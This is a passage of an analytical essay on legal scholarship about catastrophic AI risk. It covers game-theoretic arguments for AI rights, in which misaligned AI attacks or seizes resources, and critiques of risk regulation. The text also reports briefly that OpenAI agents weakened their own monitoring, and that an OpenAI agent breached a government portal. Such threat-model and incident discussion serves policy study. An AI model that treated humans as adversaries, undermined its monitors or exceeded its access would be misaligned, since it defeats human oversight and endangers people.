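In their 2024 draft, Salib and Goldstein said conflict would happen unless something changed the two sides' incentives. In a later draft, which cites sources from January 2025, they added that existing law would "actively make things worse". The published article repeats this claim, but its main payoffs are the same as in 2024. The law is probably only part of the problem, since people and a misaligned AI could want the same computers and electricity whatever the law said about ownership.

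### The prisoner's dilemma

The model treats humanity as one player and AI systems as the other. Each can attack or ignore the other. An attack is anything meant to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals, so switching off or retraining an AI counts as a human attack. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
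| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Suppose the AI expects humans to attack. It gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. If it expects humans to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. The AI does better by attacking in both cases. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

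The exact numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein say that only their relative size matters. But their order is open to question. If a surprise attack destroyed so many power stations and chip factories that the winner got less than 3,000, a player who expected peace would prefer to keep it. If a war left both sides worse off than surrender, a player who expected an attack would do better to give in. They accept that other models are possible, and chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is widely used to describe conflict and is the hardest such game to escape. That makes it a good test for a remedy, but it isn't evidence that people and AI will face that dilemma. Their claim that conflict is the default has to rest on the argument about companies and shutdown.

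Treating humanity as a single player is also a large simplification. The authors acknowledge that a company might switch off an AI for its own benefit when this was a bad risk for everyone else. Their case for treating AI systems as one player is stronger, since millions of copies with identical goals might well act together.

### Why a right to life would not be enough

The law could forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals without good reason, but its owner could still make it work all day on company projects. In this version of the game, humans choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying.

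When humans exploit an obedient AI, the new protection gives the AI 1,500 and the humans 3,500. Without it, the AI would get nothing and the humans 5,000. The AI prefers 1,500 to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and the humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so neither side wants to change course and there is peace. But the peace depends on the exploitation, because if the humans stopped exploiting the AI, it could gain 5,000 by attacking them.

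This peace is fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 or it will fight, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting it, which invites an attack. Both conditions can hold only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that if a surprise attack brought the winner 3,999 instead of 5,000, no level of protection would work.

They also doubt that people would keep their promises. Every improvement in the AI's treatment costs its owners something, so the AI would expect them to reverse it when it became expensive. The danger grows if people think AI will overtake them, because they then have a reason to attack while they are still stronger. Political scientists call this the Thucydides trap, after the ancient historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

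Some scholars want to protect AI systems because these systems might become conscious. Salib and Goldstein advise even these scholars to base their case on human safety, because philosophers disagree about what makes a being matter morally, and factory farming shows how little people will give up to spare others from suffering. If an AI did have welfare, owning property and having the right to refuse a bargain could also help the AI protect it.

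### How contracts would change the payoffs

People and AI systems could not rely on a peace treaty, because if one side destroyed the other, the victim would not be around to sue. The proposal instead depends on ordinary deals between them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked.

Without enforceable contracts, such a deal is a small prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one side keeps it, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so neither has a reason to keep it. If a court can make the cheat pay, cheating leaves each side with about 2 after legal costs, so both do better to keep the bargain and get 3.

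Each deal earns each side only 3, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but people and AI can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking at the start. The contracts also create new wealth, unlike a right to life, which only moves wealth from one side to the other.

Contract rights need other rights to support them. Without property rights, anyone could take what an AI system had earned, and without the right to sue for deliberate harm, people could threaten to destroy the system unless it accepted their terms. The authors give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which used the threat of prosecution to extort money from wealthy Jewish merchants. The authors would not give AI systems rights to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement, which could let the systems gain power quickly or in secret. The paper takes no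 firm position on voting.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of war find that countries that trade more fight less, although Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. All this evidence is about humans, who need many of the same things and can't copy themselves.

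### Would the gains from trade be large enough?

In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it had already earned, so an AI that had made 6,000 from 2,000 deals would lose 1,000 by winning a war. War might destroy some of the AI's wealth, but the AI would more plausibly keep much of the 6,000 and take the humans' wealth as well. Whatever its past profits, it would then have reason to keep the peace only if future trade were worth more than an attack now.

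The article's appendix depends on the same assumption. It describes a game of three rounds, in which each side earns 4 a round from trade and a successful attacker finishes with 10. Three rounds of trade bring 12, so trading is better than attacking. But if an attacker could add the 10 to what it had already earned, an AI with 8 after two rounds could finish with 18 by attacking in the third. Humans would expect this and attack in the second round, and the AI, expecting that, would attack in the first. According to a footnote, the main result requires a game with no fixed end.

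Future trade is also worth less if it might stop. Salib and Goldstein ignore this in their calculation and say that allowing for it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the risk is small. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance after each deal that trade will end for good. The expected value of all future deals is then

3 ÷ 0.01 = 300,

which is far below 5,000 however long the two sides are willing to wait. Trade beats an attack only if the chance of its ending is below 0.06 per cent a round. At one deal a day, that is a risk of about 20 per cent a year. The real figures could be much better or much worse, since nobody knows how the profits from trade with an AGI would compare with the spoils of defeating humanity.

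The argument works best for an AI whose goal has no end. The paper's example is an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and could always use more computing power. An AI with a short task has much less to gain from future trade. Russell's coffee-fetching robot would have no use for a thousand later contracts if it could get its coffee by disabling the person beside it. An AI with an endless goal has a reason to trade, but it also has the most to gain from taking everything.

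### Could each side trust the other?

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, a player who expects to be attacked should still attack first. The game now has two stable outcomes, peaceful trade and mutual war. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the other to help. Salib and Goldstein already recognised this in their 2024 draft.

How much trust the players need depends on the value of trade. If a player thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will attack, and lasting trade is worth *V*, it should trade when

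(1 − *p*)*V* > 1,000*p* + 5,000(1 − *p*).

| Value of lasting trade to each side | Trade is better if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1 per cent |
| 6,000 | 50 per cent |
| 10,000 | 83 per cent |

With 1,667 deals, peace would require almost complete trust. Salib and Goldstein say that trade is also the less risky choice, but with these payoffs that is true only if trade is worth more than 6,000 to each side. In their appendix the two choices tie, because a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to choose peace or war expects a payoff of 6 from either choice.

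Salib and Goldstein see the law as a way to build this trust. They consider the objection that law is irrelevant because people and AI will do whatever suits them, but reply that judges, police and companies mostly follow existing law, and that passing a statute would show AI systems what humans intend. They would grant the rights early, while people could still dominate AI at little risk, because a promise is easier to believe when it requires giving something up. But an AI would have to be competent enough to benefit from its rights, unlike the company chatbot that a customer talked into an 80 per cent discount on an £8,000 order.

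It is harder to explain why an AI should expect the rights to last. A later legislature could repeal them or tax AI earnings so heavily that they became worthless. The paper points out that foreign companies and immigrants have secure contracts in the United States even though they cannot vote in federal elections, partly because the country profits from dealing with them. But foreign companies have human owners and often governments to defend them.

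Salib and Goldstein also weaken their own case when they discuss the risk of granting rights too soon. They say that if AI systems did something terrifying, people would unite against them and the rights would probably not stand in the way. That makes the rights safer for humans but less reliable for AI. They could answer that a peaceful AI would have nothing to fear, just as honest people have little to fear from criminal law, but this would be true only if a frightened public distinguished between the AI that attacked and all the others.

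### If AI becomes much stronger than people

Trade keeps the peace between humans and AI only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect AI to eventually outperform people at every task it values, but they think trade could continue because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need a full hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

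For the same reason, the AI that hunts for primes might pay people to look after its computers, so that it could spend all its computing power on mathematics. Whether it would gain from this depends on which resource it is short of. People don't need advanced computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. But people do need energy, and the authors accept that an AI short of it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark."

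Comparative advantage explains why trading with people can be better than leaving them alone, but whether trading is better than taking what they own also depends on how much a war would destroy. The paper gives an example in which war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side would then expect to get, on average, 40 per cent of the original resources from a war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each of them more than that.

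The result is less comforting when the sides are unequal. If AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 5 per cent of resources, AI could expect to gain about 90 per cent of the world's resources by fighting. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but humans could keep less than a tenth. Trade might make that tenth worth more than everything people own today, but it might also leave them permanently dependent on AI, which some would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

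Rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had no use for human labour. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would kill humans whether or not it had rights.

### Would rights speed up the loss of control?

An AI that could earn money could also buy computers, weapons or political influence. The authors accept that rights might let a moderately powerful system grow until it no longer needed peace. They still think rights would reduce the danger overall, because in their model such a system attacks almost at once if it has no rights, so granting them can only prevent or delay the conflict.

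That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that conflict is almost certain without rights. Suppose it is certain and humans would lose half the time, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Suppose also that rights cut the chance of conflict to 40 per cent but give AI time to become unbeatable. The chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent, so rights help. But if the chance of conflict without rights were only 60 per cent, the chance of disaster would be 30 per cent, and granting rights would raise it to 40 per cent.

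Salib and Goldstein would reduce this danger by attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, or from acquiring weapons or political influence. It might also require them to record how they used their computing power and give regulators copies of their weights. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much power the AI could have gained from it, because the breach might cause no immediate harm to measure. An AI with money and contracts would at least have something to lose. But enforcing these duties requires a regulator that can detect violations by systems at least as clever as its staff, and fines deter an AI only while it still needs the legal system.

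The authors also suggest that people keep some means of inflicting heavy losses on AI in a war. An unreliable off switch or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency might be enough. Such a threat could discourage an attack, much as nuclear weapons did during the Cold War. It could also frighten an AI into striking first, unless the AI believed that people would carry out the threat only in self-defence.

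If both sides expected AI to become unbeatable, people would have a reason to attack before that happened, and AI would have a reason to expect an attack. Salib and Goldstein think gains from trade would let humans and AI avoid the Thucydides trap. Those gains would have much less effect if everyone could see that the trade would end.

The plan would also be expensive for the companies that build AI. A developer might spend billions of dollars on a system that could then refuse its offers and work for someone else. The authors accept that rights mean sharing the profits, but they don't explain how developers would recover their costs. If developers couldn't, they might build fewer such systems, which would reduce the danger in a different way.

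In a footnote to their 2024 draft, Salib and Goldstein wrote that the law should ideally delay powerful AI agents until developers could make them reliably safe, but they doubted that such a ban would work worldwide. In the published article, they say only that a ban "might be wise, if feasible". If governments could enforce even a partial delay, they would have to compare AI rights with that delay as well as with the near-certain war in the model.

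## What do scholars object to in regulation built on catastrophic risk?

Proposals for licensing, very large punitive damages and legal rights for AI all rest on the judgement that disaster is likely enough to justify changing the law now. Critics of this approach disagree with one another almost as much as with its supporters. Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, objects to regulation that treats harms as risks to manage. Gregory Dickinson, also a law professor, thinks legislators usually do more damage by hurrying than by waiting. The policy scholar Milton Mueller and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI is becoming an uncontrollable superintelligence. None of these three is a law professor, but legal scholars have begun to take up Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

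### What the word "risk" leaves out

Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), observed that American and European lawmakers had settled on much the same approach to AI, in which companies assess what might go wrong, reduce the danger and then go ahead. This is a form of risk regulation, which tries to prevent harm across a whole population, usually in advance, with tools such as impact assessments, audits and testing. She had recommended some of these tools herself and still sees good reasons to use them. Her criticism of risk regulation applies whether or not anyone builds AGI.

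Kaminski uses a fatal accident to show what changes when the law treats harm as a risk. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The employee at the wheel had been streaming a video, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. But Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one and had overridden the Volvo's built-in automatic brakes. In Volvo's tests, those brakes would have prevented the crash 17 times out of 20. The prosecution concentrated on the inattentive driver, while an inquiry into risk would examine how badly the company managed safety. Kaminski thinks the second approach gives a more accurate picture in many ways, but that anyone who describes pedestrian deaths as a risk has tacitly accepted that self-driving cars are coming and will kill some people.

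She finds the same acceptance throughout risk regulation, where officials try to fix a technology so that people can use it and seldom ask whether people should use it at all. Officials also give more weight to harms they can count, because formal risk analysis multiplies an event's probability by its measurable cost. Nobody can put a figure on the indignity of losing out on a job because software marks down applicants who wear headscarves, so officials may leave it out. Numbers can also hide political choices. Regulators made a policy decision, which looks like a scientific finding, to use a factor of 100 when converting the results of animal experiments into limits for people.

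Risk regulation often does not compensate the people it fails to protect. Kaminski argues that lawsuits, besides compensating injured people, respect their dignity and show regulators where their rules are failing.

Kaminski's objections are weakest for catastrophic risks, because nobody can compensate the victims of an extinction and a disaster on that scale harms a whole population. She concedes that risk regulation is "arguably well suited" to precautions against such risks. But she worries that nobody can measure them beforehand, because complex systems are prone to rare failures of enormous size. She borrows a comparison from network science, in which people's heights follow the same pattern, so that almost everyone is very short but now and then someone is a hundred feet tall.

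She therefore mainly criticizes the light version of risk regulation, in which companies largely assess themselves. She points out that American law has stricter traditions, such as licensing drugs and nuclear reactors, and complains that AI laws make too little use of kill switches, emergency training and fixed thresholds for shutting down a system. Arbel and colleagues could accept most of this, since they want compulsory licences, possible bans and lawsuits as well.

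Her criticism still matters under the state laws now in place. New York's RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk partly by the number of casualties or the financial damage, so exposing millions of people's medical records might not qualify. New York and California also rely heavily on what Kaminski calls enterprise risk management, in which companies organise themselves to find and reduce their own risks. In 2023 she doubted that companies would do this on the public's behalf if outsiders could not check. The Australian government did not learn for three months that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal, which gives her doubt some support.

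### Leaving new machines to old law

Dickinson objects to lawmakers' habits more than to any particular claim about AI. He argues that people first marvel at an invention, then fear it and demand a law, and that the law outlasts the fear. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion". In 1954 a Senate subcommittee investigated comic books, and publishers who feared regulation adopted a code that for decades restricted what they could print. Dickinson sees the same impulse in calls to "future-proof" the law, a phrase from the title of the 2017 symposium where Calo published his essay.

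Dickinson draws partly on Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has written at length about "technopanics", or exaggerated public alarm over new technology. He cites Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) for the argument that innovation becomes less likely when policymakers act on fear of hypothetical worst cases.

Elevators are one of his most detailed examples. In 1854, the inventor Elisha Otis demonstrated his safety brake in New York by having an assistant cut the rope holding up the platform he stood on. The brake caught after he had fallen only a few inches. When later elevators injured people, courts mostly applied ordinary negligence law, but legislatures passed detailed statutes anyway. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, or about two miles an hour. Minnesota required licensed operators, which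 probably pleased the operators' union, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Dickinson gives several reasons why such laws go wrong. Legislators cannot gather the detailed, changing knowledge they would need to write good rules for a new industry. Large companies have more to gain from shaping those rules than any single voter does, so regulation tends to serve the companies it was supposed to restrain, which economists call capture. Strict rules can also drive out small competitors. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, Bluesky withdrew from the state and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

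He prefers to rely on existing general law, and his best example is libel. Chatbots have generated false statements that an Australian mayor went to prison for bribery and that an American activist joined the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. Legislatures don't need to create a separate law of "libel by machine", because defamation law has never required a human author. In 1983 a Georgia court applied it to a telephone directory that had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On the same principles, a company can be liable if it designs its chatbot badly or keeps publishing a falsehood after learning of it.

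Letting courts develop the law case by case works well for fairly small, frequent harms, because each lawsuit helps them refine the rule. It works poorly for irreversible harms. If someone used AI to start a deadly pandemic, judges could not improve negligence law in time to help the victims, and there might not be a comparable second case. Dickinson allows for legal change that is "rare, modest, and general", and preventing an irreversible disaster is a strong candidate for an exception.

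The common law was sometimes slow even with elevators. In an 1895 case that Dickinson cites, Wisconsin's highest court threw out a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. New York's highest court did not drop that requirement for dangerous products in general until 1916. Some of the early statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which seem much more sensible than the rule about teenage operators.

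A list of false alarms is selective. It includes novels and comic books but leaves out asbestos and leaded petrol, where the people who raised the alarm were right and the law came late. Past panics are a reason to ask for evidence beyond the alarm itself, but they can't show whether a particular warning is wrong.

Dickinson's account of the printing press poses a harder problem for scholars who want to license AI. The English Crown began to license books before publication because punishing a printer afterwards could not recall the copies already in circulation. Arbel and colleagues make much the same argument about AI models that anyone can download. The Crown said it was protecting the public when it was largely protecting itself, and a government that decides which models people may use could do the same. The two cases differ because readers can answer a bad pamphlet by publishing a better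 one, and they have no such remedy against a virus made with AI.

Events in 2026 support one of Dickinson's warnings but complicate his remedy. He describes how formal rulemaking has become so slow and risky that agencies turn to informal guidance and pressure, which the public can't easily see. The secret federal framework for reviewing AI models fits that description well, but it emerged even though Congress had held back from hasty AI legislation, much as Dickinson advises. That restraint left the executive with more discretion, and officials used the export controls they already had to make Anthropic withdraw its models.

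New York's law also answers part of his worry about small competitors, because its heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers.

### Is AGI an illusion?

Mueller, who teaches public policy at Georgia Tech, rejects the idea of AGI itself. He calls it "the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He argues that the idea rests on three fallacies: that a machine's intelligence can be general and without limit, that machines have goals and a will to survive, and that superior calculation would bring unlimited physical power.

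The argument about power is the strongest. However clever a program is, it needs electricity, equipment and usually people to carry out its plans, and opponents can interfere with all of these. Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips is much less convincing once someone asks how the machine overcame every such obstacle.

Mueller's point about motives resembles the arguments of McGinnis and Calo. Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot is a good reply to all three because it doesn't depend on the robot having a human desire to survive.

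A catastrophe also doesn't require unlimited intelligence or power. Salib and Goldstein worry most about moderately powerful AI. The systems of 2026 can prove theorems, write software and break into other organisations' computers. That range of skills is broad enough to be dangerous, even if "general" is the wrong word for it. None of these systems has come close to controlling the physical world. Mueller's case therefore works against the idea of an all-powerful machine, but a regulator could reject that idea and still worry about an AI that shut down a country's hospitals.

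### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, both of Princeton University, make a more detailed argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI's abilities to keep increasing, perhaps indefinitely, but they reject the view of AI as a separate species that will escape human control. They think people can remain in charge without drastic new policies.

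They distinguish inventing a new AI method from making useful products and from diffusion, the process by which a technology spreads through society. Invention can be fast while diffusion takes decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

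AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in use. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to slow AI wherever the stakes are high.

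Narayanan and Kapoor use this gradual process to answer the paperclip argument. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system control of a factory. On this view, an AI is given more responsibility only after it has behaved sensibly at the previous level. A system might behave well only until it had enough power that it no longer needed to, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that researchers can study and learn to detect.

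They conclude that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different because no measurement will reveal whether one is coming.

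A speculative risk can still be large, however. Astronomers took the asteroid seriously while its path was uncertain, and they could measure it cheaply from a safe distance, years before it was due. But nobody knows how much time AI researchers have, and the only conclusive test of whether a very capable system will turn against people may be to build it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disputes the whole category of speculative risk, along with the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without solving alignment.

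Slow diffusion also gives little protection against what happens inside AI companies, because a developer can use its newest model internally without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. METR estimated that AI had helped to roughly double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which suggests that adoption there has been fast.

OpenAI had trusted its agents with real work, and they still weakened their own monitoring, so good behavior in earlier tests was not enough to show that they had earned that responsibility. But OpenAI noticed, investigated and published the cases, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. That kind of correction depends on people surviving the first serious failure.

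### Resilience instead of restriction

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor answered the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Thompson accepted their view of the economy. American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But he thought the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons justified stopping companies from releasing some models. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt technology. Their answer to misuse is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

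Critics of this regulation distrust safeguards built into models because a request rarely shows how the model's output will be used. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft regardless of who or what wrote the message. Likewise, a terrorist who gets a weapon recipe from a chatbot still needs materials and equipment, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances.

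Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Arbel and colleagues distrust built-in safeguards, but they conclude that government should control models before release. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that government should instead defend the places where an attack would happen.

The value of restricting AI models depends largely on how long the restrictions can keep a dangerous ability from attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models trail the leading ones by a few months at most, and they argue that preventing them from catching up would require increasingly intrusive controls over research and publishing. Suppose a restriction delays attackers by six months and hospitals need two years to secure their computers. If the hospitals start only when the model appears, the restriction shortens their period of danger from 24 months to 18. That is a real benefit, and they accept that extra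 time can help defenders, but most of the danger remains unless the hospitals start early. The example supports both restricting models and securing computers early, which is a weaker conclusion than either side's.

They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the 1990s the American government restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking possible. The principle is attractive, but it applies to companies as well as the state, because a company that releases a dangerous model imposes a risk on millions of people who never agreed to bear it.

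Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention "extraordinary" if it anticipates harm instead of responding to it, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. In May they warned that such powers tend to grow, and their warning looked more credible after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. That order burdened a developer, not anyone who had misused a model, and it relied on executive power.

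They acknowledge that resilience is politically difficult too, because it requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies to improve their defences. They think the federal government is bad at this kind of work, and they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and legal protection for safety researchers. Issuing an order to a handful of AI companies is much easier. Resilience is also less convincing against a misaligned system than against a criminal, because a capable system might look for ways around each new defence.

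Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) announced that Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, would discuss the argument with Kapoor in a podcast recording. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, endorsed much of it in a June 2026 review for the legal website Jotwell. Ohm concludes from it that strict AI safety laws would be premature, because lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets. His example is the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

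The lesson does not apply to every law about catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help however AI turns out. Much of what California and New York have since enacted is of this kind. Ohm also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too heavily on resilience. He would rather confront the few investors and companies whose profits he considers the obvious reason AGI might cause runaway harm.

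Ohm values the phrase "normal technology" mainly because it puts the burden of proof on people who say that AI will be unlike anything before it. They might turn out to be right, he writes, "but I am not betting on it." This is a fair rule for argument, since unusual claims need good evidence, but it is less satisfactory for lawmaking, because other people will also suffer if Ohm is wrong. How much proof a lawmaker needs should also depend on how much harm the law would do if the fear proved groundless. A duty to report serious incidents imposes little burden and can be repealed, so it needs far less proof than a ban on publishing model weights.

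## Does talk of extinction distract lawmakers from present harms?

A debate about extinction could be a problem even if it never led to a bad law, because it might take legislators' time away from harms people already suffer. Calo made this argument in 2017 and developed it in a 2023 essay for the magazine Undark, written in response to the one-sentence declaration on extinction that Hinton, Bengio and many technology executives signed that May.

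Calo counted some of the signatories as mentors and friends, and he thought most of them were sincere. But he saw two ways the warning served their interests. Raising the alarm about a hypothetical danger costs a company much less than dealing with biased software, surveillance, lost jobs and AI's growing energy use. Calo expected action against extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops led by "speculative philosophers" and donations to sympathetic laboratories. The warning also implies that AI is enormously powerful, which makes the people who build it seem important. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote. He added that policymakers who believed the warning might go easy on American companies for fear of losing to China.

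Calo claims that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms, draw away money and research, and shape the law in the industry's favour. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. His criticism also depends on the danger being small, since paying attention to a large danger is not a distraction. Calo called the risk low because he saw no obvious path from the models of 2023 to a hostile or uncontainable AI.

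### What people worry about after reading the warnings

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All were volunteers from Prolific, an online research service, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

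Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

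The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm, and those ratings rose slightly in the first experiment. Participants consistently considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result from the May experiment does suggest distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger June experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The experiments therefore give no consistent sign of distraction, but they don't rule out a small effect.

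The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the participants were members of the public who had just read five headlines, whereas Calo was worried about prolonged attention and about officials with limited budgets. Participants can rate every danger as serious, but a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more cautiously treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions.

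### Whether attention is a fixed sum

Calo acknowledged that society can in theory deal with both kinds of harm, but argued that in practice "money and attention are finite". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) replies that concern about one danger can increase attention to the other.

Swoboda and his colleagues set out the distraction argument formally. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, allows companies to frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. Its second premise is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and his colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused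 it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They find most of these links unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. A company that deliberately frightened the public would also invite regulation. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people.

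Their comparison with other industries is less convincing. They observe that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products, unlike the AI executives who signed the declaration. But Calo suspected AI companies of emphasising a remote danger partly to avoid dealing with nearer ones, so a company that warns of extinction may still be playing down other risks.

Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data might reduce present harms but do little to prevent extinction, so a regulator who feared extinction might give it a lower priority. Co-author Risto Uuk has an interest in the conclusion because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, though readers can check each step of the argument themselves.

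### Money and research

There is much less evidence that talk of extinction diverts money from work on present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper sceptical of one of the main arguments for existential risk, reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on that risk. This is a huge sum for a small field, but it doesn't show that anyone else lost money. A donor who feared extinction might never have funded research on biased hiring software anyway.

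Calo pointed out that investors had rewarded technology companies for laying off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff. But by his account, shareholders dislike the cost of such work, and they would dislike it even if no one talked about extinction. If the estimate Kolt reported is roughly right, research on AI safety was also too small a share of the field to have displaced much else. A proper test would compare what the same funders spent on bias, privacy and labour before and after the warnings became prominent. Until someone makes that comparison, the claim that talk of extinction diverts money from present harms is a plausible guess.

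### What state legislatures passed

Talk of extinction does not appear to have distracted state legislatures from present harms. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026), a memo for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, examined 276 state laws related to AI from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 82 concerned deepfakes, 24 automated decisions and discrimination, and 10 chatbots. Only California and New York had by then passed laws on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models.

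Bills show a similar pattern. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) reports that a fifth of the AI bills of 2025 dealt with government's own use of AI, another 113 with consumer protection, and 91 with transparency and labelling.

The pattern continued in 2026. States had passed another 109 AI laws by July 1, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). Fourteen dealt with companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, while only Illinois was about to enact a new frontier-model law.

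The states that regulate frontier models have also acted on present harms. California and New York each passed a frontier-model law and a companion-chatbot law in 2025. Illinois had already restricted the use of AI in therapy and barred employers from using predictive software to discriminate, including by using an applicant's ZIP code as a substitute for race.

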